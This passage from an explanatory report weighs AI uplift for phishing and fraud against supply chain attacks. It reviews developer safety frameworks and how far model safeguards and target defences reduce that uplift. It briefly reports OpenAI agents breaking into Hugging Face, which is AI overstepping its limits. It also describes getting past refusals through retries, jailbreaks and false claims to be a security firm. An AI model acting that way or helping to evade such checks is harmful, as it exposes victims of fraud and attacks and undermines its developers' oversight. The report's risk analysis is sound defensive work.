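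NotPetya shows how much damage a rare supply chain attack can do. The Russian worm first spread in 2017 through a poisoned update to Ukrainian accounting software and caused roughly $10 billion of damage, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). A model that used the average damage from ordinary package attacks would miss almost all of the risk from another attack like NotPetya.

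The factors also affect each other. In the invented example, AI raises the average fraudster's income from $20,000 to $100,000 a year. That would surely attract more fraudsters, but the formula keeps their number at 100 unless someone changes it by hand. Companies that lost more money would also spend more on protection, but the SaferAI models keep defences fixed.

Finally, a list of attack steps may leave out what AI changes most. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to categories in ATT&CK, and every observation fitted at least one. But ATT&CK had no category for an AI that runs the whole attack and changes plans without a person, which distinguished the most dangerous attackers. Such an agent could make the whole attack faster without being better than a human at any one step.

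### Asking experts for the total

Researchers can ask people directly how much harm they expect, instead of multiplying many small estimates. Those people can allow for new attackers, better defences and anything else a formula leaves out, but nobody can check how they did it.

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, used both methods for worms that destroy data. They asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters with good track records to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the powerful attack code these worms need. The step-by-step model implied an extra $1–10 billion of damage a year from the first major attack. When respondents were asked directly, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their estimates of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold.

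The methods give roughly the same size of effect, which is some evidence that the multiplication didn't introduce a large error. But each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, and they had all read an earlier version of the report, so their direct answers may have relied on the same analysis. The results also can't be applied to fraud or phishing, because the worms spread without anyone clicking on anything.

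The survey's respondents estimated that there are about a million attackers at OC1, between 10,000 and 100,000 at OC2, and between 100 and 1,000 at OC3. Because the formula multiplies by the number of attackers, a tenfold range in that number means a tenfold range in estimated yearly harm. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now think both dates are probably too late.

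For cybercrime as a whole, the best recent source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. The losses that victims report to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert in the survey predicted that the losses would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many respondents named deception with AI, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, as a main driver.

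Criminals use AI in both forecast scenarios, so the 52% gap between them does not measure the uplift from AI. The gap is also small compared with the uncertainty about the trend in losses. If losses kept growing as they did between 2022 and 2025, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, more than the experts expect even with rapid progress.

The past figures may be more useful than the forecasts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a numerical prediction can visibly fail. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses don't move, something is wrong with the model. The FBI's figures allow a crude test like this. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so that year is close to a baseline without AI. Reported losses doubled over the next three years, so AI can't have much more than doubled them by 2025, unless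 something else was pushing losses down or victims reported a smaller share of them. A particular type of fraud may still have grown much faster than the total.

### Trials that gave people AI

Experiments could replace some of the guesses about efficacy. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI help with hacking, a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people hacking challenges and let half of them use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

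In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed any of the three full attack chains. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them carry out an attack.

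The lack of a significant result doesn't rule out uplift, because the trial may have been too small to detect an effect of the size it found. If novices made up half of the participants, there were only about 40 novices in each group, and a gap of 20 points could arise by chance. The chatbots also refused at least one request from half of the people who used them, so an attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

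The result became outdated within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), much the same team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic models from early 2026. It solved each of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas many of the earlier participants had failed when given eight hours and a chatbot. The researchers gave Claude Code instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

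This second test had no control group and no new human participants, but neither was really needed to show that someone who can install the software can now solve these challenges. It is much weaker evidence about real attacks, because the target systems had flaws and nobody was defending them. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders. In one case, a model solved a challenge partly by using progress that a different model had left on the target.

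Researchers disagree about whether novices or experts gain more. RAND's numbers suggest that novices do, while results from a competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggest that experts do. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that, among 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without, experienced teams gained considerably and less skilled ones did worse. Unlike RAND's participants, the teams presumably chose whether to use AI, so those with and without it may have differed in other ways.

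Skill with AI may explain part of the conflict. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that people who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI scored competitively, while people with moderate hacking skills and little experience of AI solved few challenges. Under time pressure, many teams stopped working alongside the AI and handed it whole tasks. As agents improve, more attackers will probably do the same, and their results will depend less on their own skills.

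### Putting measured values into the formula

These trials tested hacking and didn't measure how well people deceive others with AI. The phishing experiments are the best source for that step. The fairest comparison at TU Braunschweig gave a factor of about 1.8, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.5. If people in the invented fraud became 1.8 times as likely to believe a message, and attempts doubled as before, the yearly harm would be $7.2 million, with a range of $4.8 million to $10 million.

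The number of attempts matters more, and no experiment has measured it. With the same factor of 1.8, the harm would be $3.6 million if AI led to no extra attempts and $36 million if it led to ten times as many. A tenfold rise is quite possible when a tailored email costs $0.03, unless fraudsters run short of people to move the money. Another phishing experiment would narrow the smaller of the two ranges, but not the range from $3.6 million to $36 million.

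Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose improving such estimates with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors depend on which. They would start from expert judgement and update it as evidence arrives. Suppose experts think that one maintainer in ten would give up a password, and are as confident as if they had seen 2 out of 20 do so. If 10 of 30 volunteers in a later test gave up a dummy password, the combined estimate would be 12 out of 50, or 24%. The method works well for steps that researchers can test, but there are few observations of the number of attackers, so the original guess for that would hardly change.

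Companies may soon have to publish such figures anyway. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks developers who sign it to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no agreement on what those methods are. Two companies could follow the code in good faith, one using human experts and the other simulated ones, and publish estimates for the same attack that differ tenfold.

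## How severe is this uplift beside lesser misuse?

An estimate of yearly harm combines how often attacks succeed with how bad each success is. Severity is only the second of these. A fraud that happens every minute can be mild, and an attack that happens once in twenty years can be severe. Five questions cover most of what makes one event worse than another:

1. How much does it cost?
2. How many people or organisations does it harm?
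3. Can anyone undo the damage?
4. Do essential services stop, such as hospitals, ports or power?
5. Does it hit many victims at once, so that they all need the same help in the same week?

| Misuse | Loss per event | Victims per event | Can anyone undo it? | Do essential services stop? | Many at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam | Almost nothing | Many annoyed, few harmed | Yes | No | No |
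| Petty fraud | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | One | Seldom | No | No |
| Business email compromise | About $130,000 | One organisation | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | Rarely | No |
| Targeted espionage | Hard to price | One or a few | No, because the secrets are out | No | Rarely |
| Compromise of a widely used component | From nothing to about $10 billion | Up to thousands | Partly | Sometimes | Yes |
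| Biological weapon | Up to millions of deaths | Whole populations | No | Yes | Yes |

These placements are rough, and some rows cover a huge range. For example, most poisoned packages do little harm, and the $10 billion figure comes from a single attack, NotPetya.

### What ordinary fraud costs

The best official figures on fraud come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Victims reported losing $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). IC3 lists business email compromise as the second-largest category at $3 billion, after investment fraud at $8.6 billion.

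The 2024 figures are more useful for estimating the loss per event. Nacha's *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) reports 21,442 complaints and close to $2.8 billion in losses, or about $130,000 per complaint. The number of complaints in 2023 was only 47 higher. Losses from business email compromise rose by roughly 9% in 2025, much less than total cybercrime losses did. If AI has made this fraud much more effective, something else has largely offset the effect.

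Phishing and spoofing produced 191,561 complaints in 2025, more than any other crime. But they aren't among the ten costliest types, and the tenth cost $282 million, so the average loss per complaint must have been below $1,500. The average loss from business email compromise was at least 88 times as large. However, a victim whose stolen password leads to a redirected payment probably appears under business email compromise. If so, the phishing figure mostly measures attacks that went no further and understates the harm a good phishing email can cause.

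The FBI also counted AI-related fraud for the first time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million. That is about $40,000 per complaint, twice the average for all complaints, but only 4% of total losses. Some of these victims would have lost the money even if the scammers hadn't used AI, so the figure doesn't measure uplift.

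### NotPetya and SolarWinds

The two best-known supply chain attacks had very different results, though they began in much the same way. In both, Russian state hackers put malicious code into a software update, and customers installed it because they trusted the supplier.

NotPetya spread in June 2017 through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom didn't bring the files back. The worm disrupted Ukrainian banks, hospitals and ministries, and it reached multinationals with offices in Ukraine. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and it lost up to $300 million. The whole attack cost an estimated $10 billion, about half of the losses that victims reported to the FBI for all kinds of cybercrime in 2025.

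About 18,000 organisations installed the compromised SolarWinds update in 2020, but the US government later found that the attackers had gone on to exploit only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of those who installed it. The attackers stole information and left the systems running, so the attack didn't close ports or force hospitals to turn patients away. Nobody has a good estimate of what the stolen information was worth.

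The SolarWinds attack was less destructive than NotPetya because the attackers were spies. They had a way into thousands of organisations and could have tried to wreck systems at many of them. AI that helps someone get malicious code into a popular component helps spies and saboteurs equally. That is a reason to grade the help by what the access allows rather than by what most attackers have done with it. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil company Rosneft, which suggests that attackers can't always limit the damage to what they intended.

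Well-resourced state groups carried out both attacks without needing AI. The severity of the *uplift* therefore depends on whether AI would let weaker groups do something similar, or let states do it more often. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, such as the XZ attack and the simulated attacks by AI agents.

### The case for stricter treatment, and the reply

People who want stricter treatment of AI help with supply chain compromise usually start with the reach of these attacks. A fraudster who deceives the right software maintainer gets access to thousands of companies without any of them making a mistake, whereas deceiving a finance clerk yields only one company's money.

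Unlike a fraud against a single clerk, a poisoned update also harms people who never install it. Attackers mostly exploit flaws that already have fixes, so security depends on people installing updates quickly. If poisoned updates become common, cautious people will wait before installing anything, and known flaws will stay open on their machines for longer.

Supply chain compromise can also cause correlated losses. An insurer can cover thousands of companies against separate frauds because it knows roughly how many will happen each year. If all those companies use the same compromised component, the insurer may have to pay them all at once, and they will all need the same few specialists to rebuild their systems. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, warned of correlated losses in a report that Insurance Times (2026) covered. The report is about dependence on a few AI and cloud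 providers, but the same reasoning applies to a package that thousands of companies install. William Altman, who wrote the report, also thinks that a company's ability to recover may come to affect the size of these losses more than traditional prevention does.

The counterargument is that small frauds happen far more often than disasters. Victims reported losses to the FBI of $16.6 billion in 2024 and almost $21 billion in 2025, which together are nearly four times the damage from NotPetya. The real total is higher because, as CyberScoop points out, an unknown number of victims never report their losses.

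Fraud also hits people who can't easily absorb the loss. According to CyberScoop, victims aged 60 or over filed 201,000 complaints in 2025 and lost nearly $7.75 billion, about 37% of the total. They lost an average of about $38,600 each. Maersk's $300 million loss was about 1% of its revenue that year, and it recovered within weeks, but a retired person who loses $38,600 may never earn it back. Adding up the dollars assumes that each dollar lost is equally bad, whoever loses it, which most people would reject if they thought about it.

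This reply makes a strong point about fraud but a weaker one about AI, because much of the $21 billion would have been lost without AI. The relevant comparison is between the extra fraud and the extra supply chain attacks that AI makes possible.

### Expected loss against the worst case

Suppose AI has the following effects over a year. The $3 billion baseline for business email compromise comes from the FBI, and the other numbers are invented.

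| Misuse | Effect of AI | Extra expected loss per year | Loss from one very bad event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 20% more losses | $600 million | $25 million, as at Arup |
| Compromise of a widely used component | Chance of a $10 billion attack rises from 5% to 10% | $500 million | $10 billion |
| Biological weapon | Chance of an attack that kills a million people rises from 0.01% to 0.02% | 100 deaths | A million deaths |

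AI help with business email compromise has a slightly higher expected loss than AI help with supply chain attacks, but the worst single supply chain attack is 400 times as bad as the worst single email compromise. Biological weapons rank first on both measures if a life is valued at $10 million, within the range US agencies use, because 100 deaths a year then count as $1 billion.

The $600 million would mean about 4,600 more defrauded companies every year, at $130,000 each. The chance of at least one $10 billion attack in a decade, meanwhile, would rise from 40% to 65%.

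The ranking by expected loss depends heavily on uncertain estimates. If the rare attack cost $30 billion instead of $10 billion, the supply chain uplift would add $1.5 billion a year in expected losses, well above the extra fraud. If the cost stayed at $10 billion but AI raised the chance of an attack only from 5% to 5.5%, the uplift would add $50 million, a twelfth of the extra fraud. Nobody knows which of these estimates is closest to the truth. The ranking by worst case is much more stable, but only because it ignores how much AI changes the chance of an attack, so an AI that barely helped a supply chain attacker would rank the same as one that carried out the whole attack.

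Which ranking to use depends on the decision. A police force or bank with a fixed budget should mostly go by expected loss, since it can move staff next year if fraud falls. An AI developer about to release a model has more reason to look at the worst case, especially if it is publishing the parameters and can't take them back. But the worst case should count only where some evidence suggests the model makes it more likely.

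### Where developers and the EU draw the line

AI companies usually publish two kinds of rules. Safety frameworks cover the most severe harms and can stop or delay a model's release. Usage policies cover other prohibited uses. Help with phishing falls almost entirely under usage policies, while help with supply chain attacks can fall under both.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the highest dollar threshold. It counts harm as severe only if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even $200 billion would equal the damage from twenty attacks the size of NotPetya, or nearly ten years of victim-reported losses to the FBI at the 2025 rate. OpenAI says it set the threshold high on purpose and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms.

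The framework tracks three areas closely: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is "net new" if nobody could have caused the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. Phishing is much older than that, but personalised emails for $0.03 each arguably count as net new. Phishing is excluded because it doesn't meet the severity requirement.

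Each tracked area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a goal.

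OpenAI evidently didn't intend its High threshold to include phishing. Read literally, the threshold could include it, since models had removed the main bottleneck in tailored messages by 2024, but OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its most advanced models still couldn't pose severe risks in cybersecurity. An agent that won a maintainer's trust, hid malicious code and released it without human help would fit the High threshold much better and might come close to Critical. The framework mentions social engineering only as a step an autonomous agent might need to take in a larger attack.

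*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticizes the High threshold for focusing on automation, because AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. If AI let a person attempting an attack like the one on XZ earn the trust of eight projects' maintainers in the time one project used to take, that would be a large uplift without full automation.

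The same critique argues that the stakes of misuse are fairly low while a company runs the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably happen first and the company can then withdraw the model. This seems right for fraud, which produces a steady flow of complaints, but is less reassuring for supply chain attacks. The XZ attackers spent more than two years without doing visible harm, and NotPetya did most of its damage within hours.

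The first version of the framework, from 2023, also covered persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had removed this category. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the solutions lay with society as a whole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, since a problem that needs a response from society may still need one from the company. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, an AI persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Such an AI could also get almost any finance clerk to make a transfer, so dropping the category removed the part of the framework closest to social engineering.

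OpenAI is changing the framework again. It announced the rewrite in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices. The old thresholds seem to have stayed in use. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November and rated it Critical, The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explained the rating in terms that match the 2025 definition.

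OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets a much lower threshold. It is meant to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses "arising from a single incident". NotPetya caused ten times that loss. Business email compromise costs $3 billion a year but doesn't meet the threshold, because each case is a separate incident and it would take about 7,700 typical cases to reach $1 billion. One automated campaign against thousands of companies might count as a single incident, but the document doesn't specify this.

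The same framework lists the four risks that OpenAI assesses for these laws: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Help with supply chain attacks belongs under cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks and has three tiers. The middle tier includes long, stealthy campaigns, and the XZ attack fits that description. Help with ordinary phishing would probably stay in the lowest tier, which covers known methods of attack.

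OpenAI describes harmful manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations, election interference and public opinion, although social engineering would seem to belong there too. It calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and prefers to monitor users after release instead of testing models beforehand. The cyber tiers mostly cover technical skill, so an AI that is very good at deceiving individual employees could receive little scrutiny under either category.

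Anthropic's bar is higher still, though it doesn't use a dollar figure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) addresses "catastrophic" risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The policy's weapons thresholds cover AI that helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. For the second, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. Two further thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Phishing campaigns and typical package attacks fall far below all of these thresholds.

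Both instead fall under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which explicitly bans phishing, social engineering and spam. It also bans malware, unauthorised access through technical attacks or deception, and automated tools for compromising many systems. The attacker who wrote to Ines would have broken several of its rules, including one against inventing organisations to mislead people about who is behind them. The policy doesn't rank these violations by severity, so a spam email and a worm both count as violations. Anthropic's enforcement staff have to judge how serious each one is, and can respond with anything from a warning to a ban.

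Google's arrangement is similar. Its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has a cyber threshold for models that help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale, and a manipulation threshold for models that can substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. The manipulation threshold fits social engineering better than OpenAI's wording does, but it also requires harm on a severe scale, which rules out everyday fraud. Google's prohibited use policy bans help with spam, phishing and malware.

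### Why a single request is hard to grade

All of these rules are easier to apply to a finished attack than to a request. The university in Braunschweig sent its staff thousands of fake conference invitations as training, and a criminal could ask a model for such an invitation in exactly the same words as someone running the training.

Intelligence gathering has the same problem. A journalist investigating a fraudster may want to connect an anonymous account to a real name, which Lermen and colleagues showed AI agents could do. A real foundation that funds open-source work would run the same search as the attacker who found Ines, looking for maintainers who work alone and have asked for sponsors.

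Anthropic tries to separate these cases by purpose and permission. Its policy allows security testing with the system owner's authorisation, and journalism as long as the reporter doesn't use the results to harass or harm the target. The ban on phishing has no separate exception for training exercises, perhaps because a test the employer has approved isn't fraud. Google's policy allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. But a model usually can't check a user's purpose or permission. The attackers described in Anthropic's November 2025 report got help by claiming to be a security firm.

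The more severe the possible harm, the less doubt about who is asking should be acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 of every 100 people who ask for a fake phishing email are criminals, that each would do $500 more harm with it, and that the other 98 would each save $30 of work. Helping everyone does $1,000 of harm and $2,940 of good. Now suppose that 100 people ask whether a hidden change to a popular package would get past a reviewer. Only one is a criminal, but he would do an average of $100,000 more harm with the answer, and the other 99 would save $300 each. Helping everyone does $100,000 of harm and $29,700 of good, even though a smaller share of the people asking are criminals. If the criminal could get the same answer elsewhere, helping him would add no harm, and refusing would only make the other 99 lose their savings.

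The most severe attacks may involve the most innocent-looking requests. A phishing email is visibly deceptive, but most of what Jia Tan did in the XZ attack was ordinary maintenance, and anyone who asked an AI for help with it would have looked like a conscientious volunteer. The malicious part can also be split into pieces that each look like normal programming. Grading requests one at a time will therefore tend to catch petty fraud more easily than a slow supply chain attack.

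For the most capable cyber models, developers have begun to assess who is asking as well as what they ask for. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* describes a model that only vetted customers can use. According to OpenAI, it helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to the maintainers along with proposed fixes. The same list would be extremely valuable to someone planning an attack like NotPetya. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly lets approved users apply for looser restrictions.

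Vetting works best for security professionals, who can usually show proof of an employer or a contract. It works less well for the people who maintain much of the world's shared code. A volunteer like Ines may have no employer to vouch for her, but she has as good a reason as anyone to ask how an attacker might hide malicious code in her package.

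## How much of the uplift do safeguards and defences take away?

A model's safeguards and the target's defences both reduce how much AI helps an attacker, so the real uplift is what remains when both are in place. Many of the tests described so far removed at least one of them. AISI, for example, switched off the classifiers, and its simulated company networks had no security staff.

A safeguard on the model reduces the uplift because it limits the help an attacker gets from AI. A defence at the target also stops attackers who don't use AI, which is why the payment checks in the invented supplier fraud cut the harm but not the uplift. A defence reduces the uplift only if it works especially well against attacks that AI has improved. Some defences increase it. For example, a filter that recognises known phishing messages stops a criminal who sends everybody the same email, but misses a criminal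 who uses AI to write each person a different one.

### What AI companies block

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. Staff review past traffic and ban accounts, and some companies let only vetted customers use the strongest cyber functions.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general model, complied with 1.5% of requests for advanced attack techniques. Sol still complied with only 2.0% under the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, which removes the classifiers, so the model's own refusals stopped nearly all the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires a separate approval, complied with 95.0%.

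Refusals work less well against people who try to get around them. Sol refused 59% of a set of jailbreaks (requests designed to bypass safeguards) and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). But an attacker who is refused can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and each one gives the company another chance to notice the account. OpenAI says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

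The website Anti-Abuse reports that Anthropic's classifiers also kept Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks in Anthropic's internal tests. But nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers, and Anthropic had set them to block requests outright. In normal use, a flagged request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, so an attacker may still get some help. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, and found none (SecurityWeek), though an attacker may need only a narrow one.

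Classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic says that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions never trigger the switch to the older model, but most users never ask about security, so the switch could be much more common in security work. If, say, one session in ten involved security work and all the switches happened in those sessions, up to half of the security sessions would be affected.

Bans are probably the weakest of these measures, because a banned attacker can open another account or buy stolen access from a service like Jet Night. A stolen account is more valuable if it has access to a restricted model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which rarely refuses requests. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual accounts in its vetted programme since September 2026.

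Companies also need to connect requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days (The Hacker News (2026)), which could help it detect an attack that takes a week or two. For an attack as slow as the one on XZ Utils, which took 28 months, most of the evidence would fall outside that period unless something raised suspicion earlier.

### Why phishing is harder to block

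A phishing email may contain nothing unusual, like the fake conference invitations in Braunschweig. That makes it harder to recognise from its content than an exploit for an unknown flaw, which few people have a good reason to request. In the 2024 preprint of their phishing study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported that the models never refused to research the targets. Most refused requests that were openly about phishing, but these refusals were easy to get around.

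Anthropic's rules for the Fable 5 classifiers reflect this difference. They list supply chain compromise, and phishing that delivers malware, among the uses to always block. Fraud and social engineering without malware are outside the classifiers' scope, although separate classifiers cover some out-of-scope topics. Identifying people from public sources counts as "low-risk dual use", which Anthropic generally expects to allow, though it blocks a large fraction of these requests as a precaution. The attacker who wrote to Ines could therefore have had more trouble getting help with the hidden code than with his letters.

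Even perfect safeguards at the big AI companies would do little about phishing. Czybik and colleagues used small models on a single graphics card and raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. Nobody can withdraw those models, and no company sees what people type into them.

### Models that anyone can download

Attackers who need more technical help can also use open-weight models, but these are weaker than the best closed models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of the best open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, the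 gap had been 6 to 10 months.

Safeguards barely slowed these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI simply asked again. Running the models was also cheap. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, though DeepSeek didn't get as far.

If the gap stays this small, safeguards on closed models only delay help with hacking by several months. Once an open-weight model can do a task, keeping a closed model from doing it removes very little uplift. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks works on the same principle. A jailbreak that helped someone find the Log4Shell flaw would have been severe in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

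Open-weight models may take longer to catch up on the most advanced attacks. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether they will match the large jump it saw in two closed models in April 2026. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks (The Decoder). Kimi K3 helped develop exploits without refusing.

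### Stopping a fraud after the message is written

Safeguards on models do little against phishing, so targets have to provide most of the protection themselves. The main defences block different steps of an attack, and some depend much less than others on people recognising a fake.

| Defence | Step it blocks | Does a more convincing message weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email filter | Delivery | Yes, if it looks for known messages or clumsy wording |
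| Awareness training | The click or reply | Yes |
| Passkey or hardware security key | Capture of the login | Hardly |
| Payment check through a second channel | The transfer | Only if the message persuades staff to skip the check |

UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with some 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month, and its filters block half of them. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) notes that a filter with a 99.9% success rate could still let through about 15,000 potentially malicious emails a month, or roughly two for every three employees.

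AI might catch some of the rest. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails, 363 of which were phishing. It detected 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. It did worst on 53 everyday phishing emails from online databases, catching only 81%. The averages in the preprint imply that all ten misses were in this group, so the model caught all 301 AI-written emails. GPT-4o did much worse.

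If this result held in real inboxes, AI detection would reduce the uplift as well as the harm, because it worked better on AI-written emails than on ordinary phishing. But the researchers generated all 301 emails with the same tool, and Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion. An attacker writing from a hijacked account would remove that clue.

The false alarm rate is even less certain, because only 18 of the emails were legitimate. None of them was flagged, but that could plausibly have happened even if the true rate were as high as 15%. At UC San Diego Health, even a 1% rate would mean up to 150,000 wrongly flagged emails a month, or six to seven per employee, and people who saw that many false warnings would start to ignore them.

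Two large field tests of **awareness training** had disappointing results. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month randomised trial of more than 19,500 employees at the same hospital system in 2023. Employees who clicked on a simulated phishing link saw either training material or, in the control group, an error page. Training lowered the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of phishing message mattered far more, since some fooled 1–2% of recipients and others more than 30%.

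One reason is that few people read the material. More than half of training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive session did better afterwards, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers also found no link between how recently someone had taken the yearly security course and how well they did in the tests. Everyone had to take that course, so this doesn't show how they would have done without it.

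Lain and colleagues' earlier 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees found no benefit from training and some sign of harm. More positive results came mostly from laboratory studies, whose volunteers often spent several minutes on the material, or from companies that didn't compare trained staff with a control group.

In relative terms, trained employees in the hospital trial were about 9.5% less likely to fail. Suppose a company introduced such training just as attackers began to personalise their emails with AI. If the factor of 1.8 from Braunschweig applied, the company would still see about 1.6 times as many clicks as before. Training may have other benefits, such as more reports to the security team, but the trial measured only failures.

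**Passkeys and hardware security keys** protect an account even if the victim believes the attacker's message. A victim can type a password or a texted code into a false page, and the attacker can pass both on to the real site. A security key produces a response tied to the address of the page that asks for it, so a response given to the false page doesn't work on the real one. If Ines's registry had accepted only a key, she could have trusted the foundation completely and still not given the attacker a usable login. Keys don't protect the account if the attacker controls the victim's computer, as in the axios attack, because he can wait for her to log in and then use her session.

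**Payment checks** also don't require the clerk to spot the fake. She calls the supplier on a number the company already has and asks whether the bank details have really changed. The channel has to be one the attacker didn't supply. The employee at Arup got a second opinion of sorts by joining a video call, but the fraudsters had set up that call. The check can withstand better AI only if staff follow the rule, and an urgent message from a convincing director is designed to make them break it. There seems to be no field trial of payment checks as large as the ones on training, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning about how they work.

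### Protecting packages and the people who install them

Package registries can make it harder to take over a maintainer's account or publish in their name. Help Net Security's *Open-source attacks move through normal development workflows* describes a report by the security company ReversingLabs, which found that malware fell significantly on PyPI in 2025 and even further on NuGet, a registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. Both declines came as the registries strengthened account protection and publishing controls.

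The decline on PyPI is encouraging, but its timing doesn't prove that the controls caused it. Attackers also turned to less protected platforms, so some attacks probably moved instead of disappearing. npm had the large majority of the malicious packages that year. A registry's users benefit whether attacks move or disappear, but the gain for software as a whole is smaller than PyPI's figures suggest.

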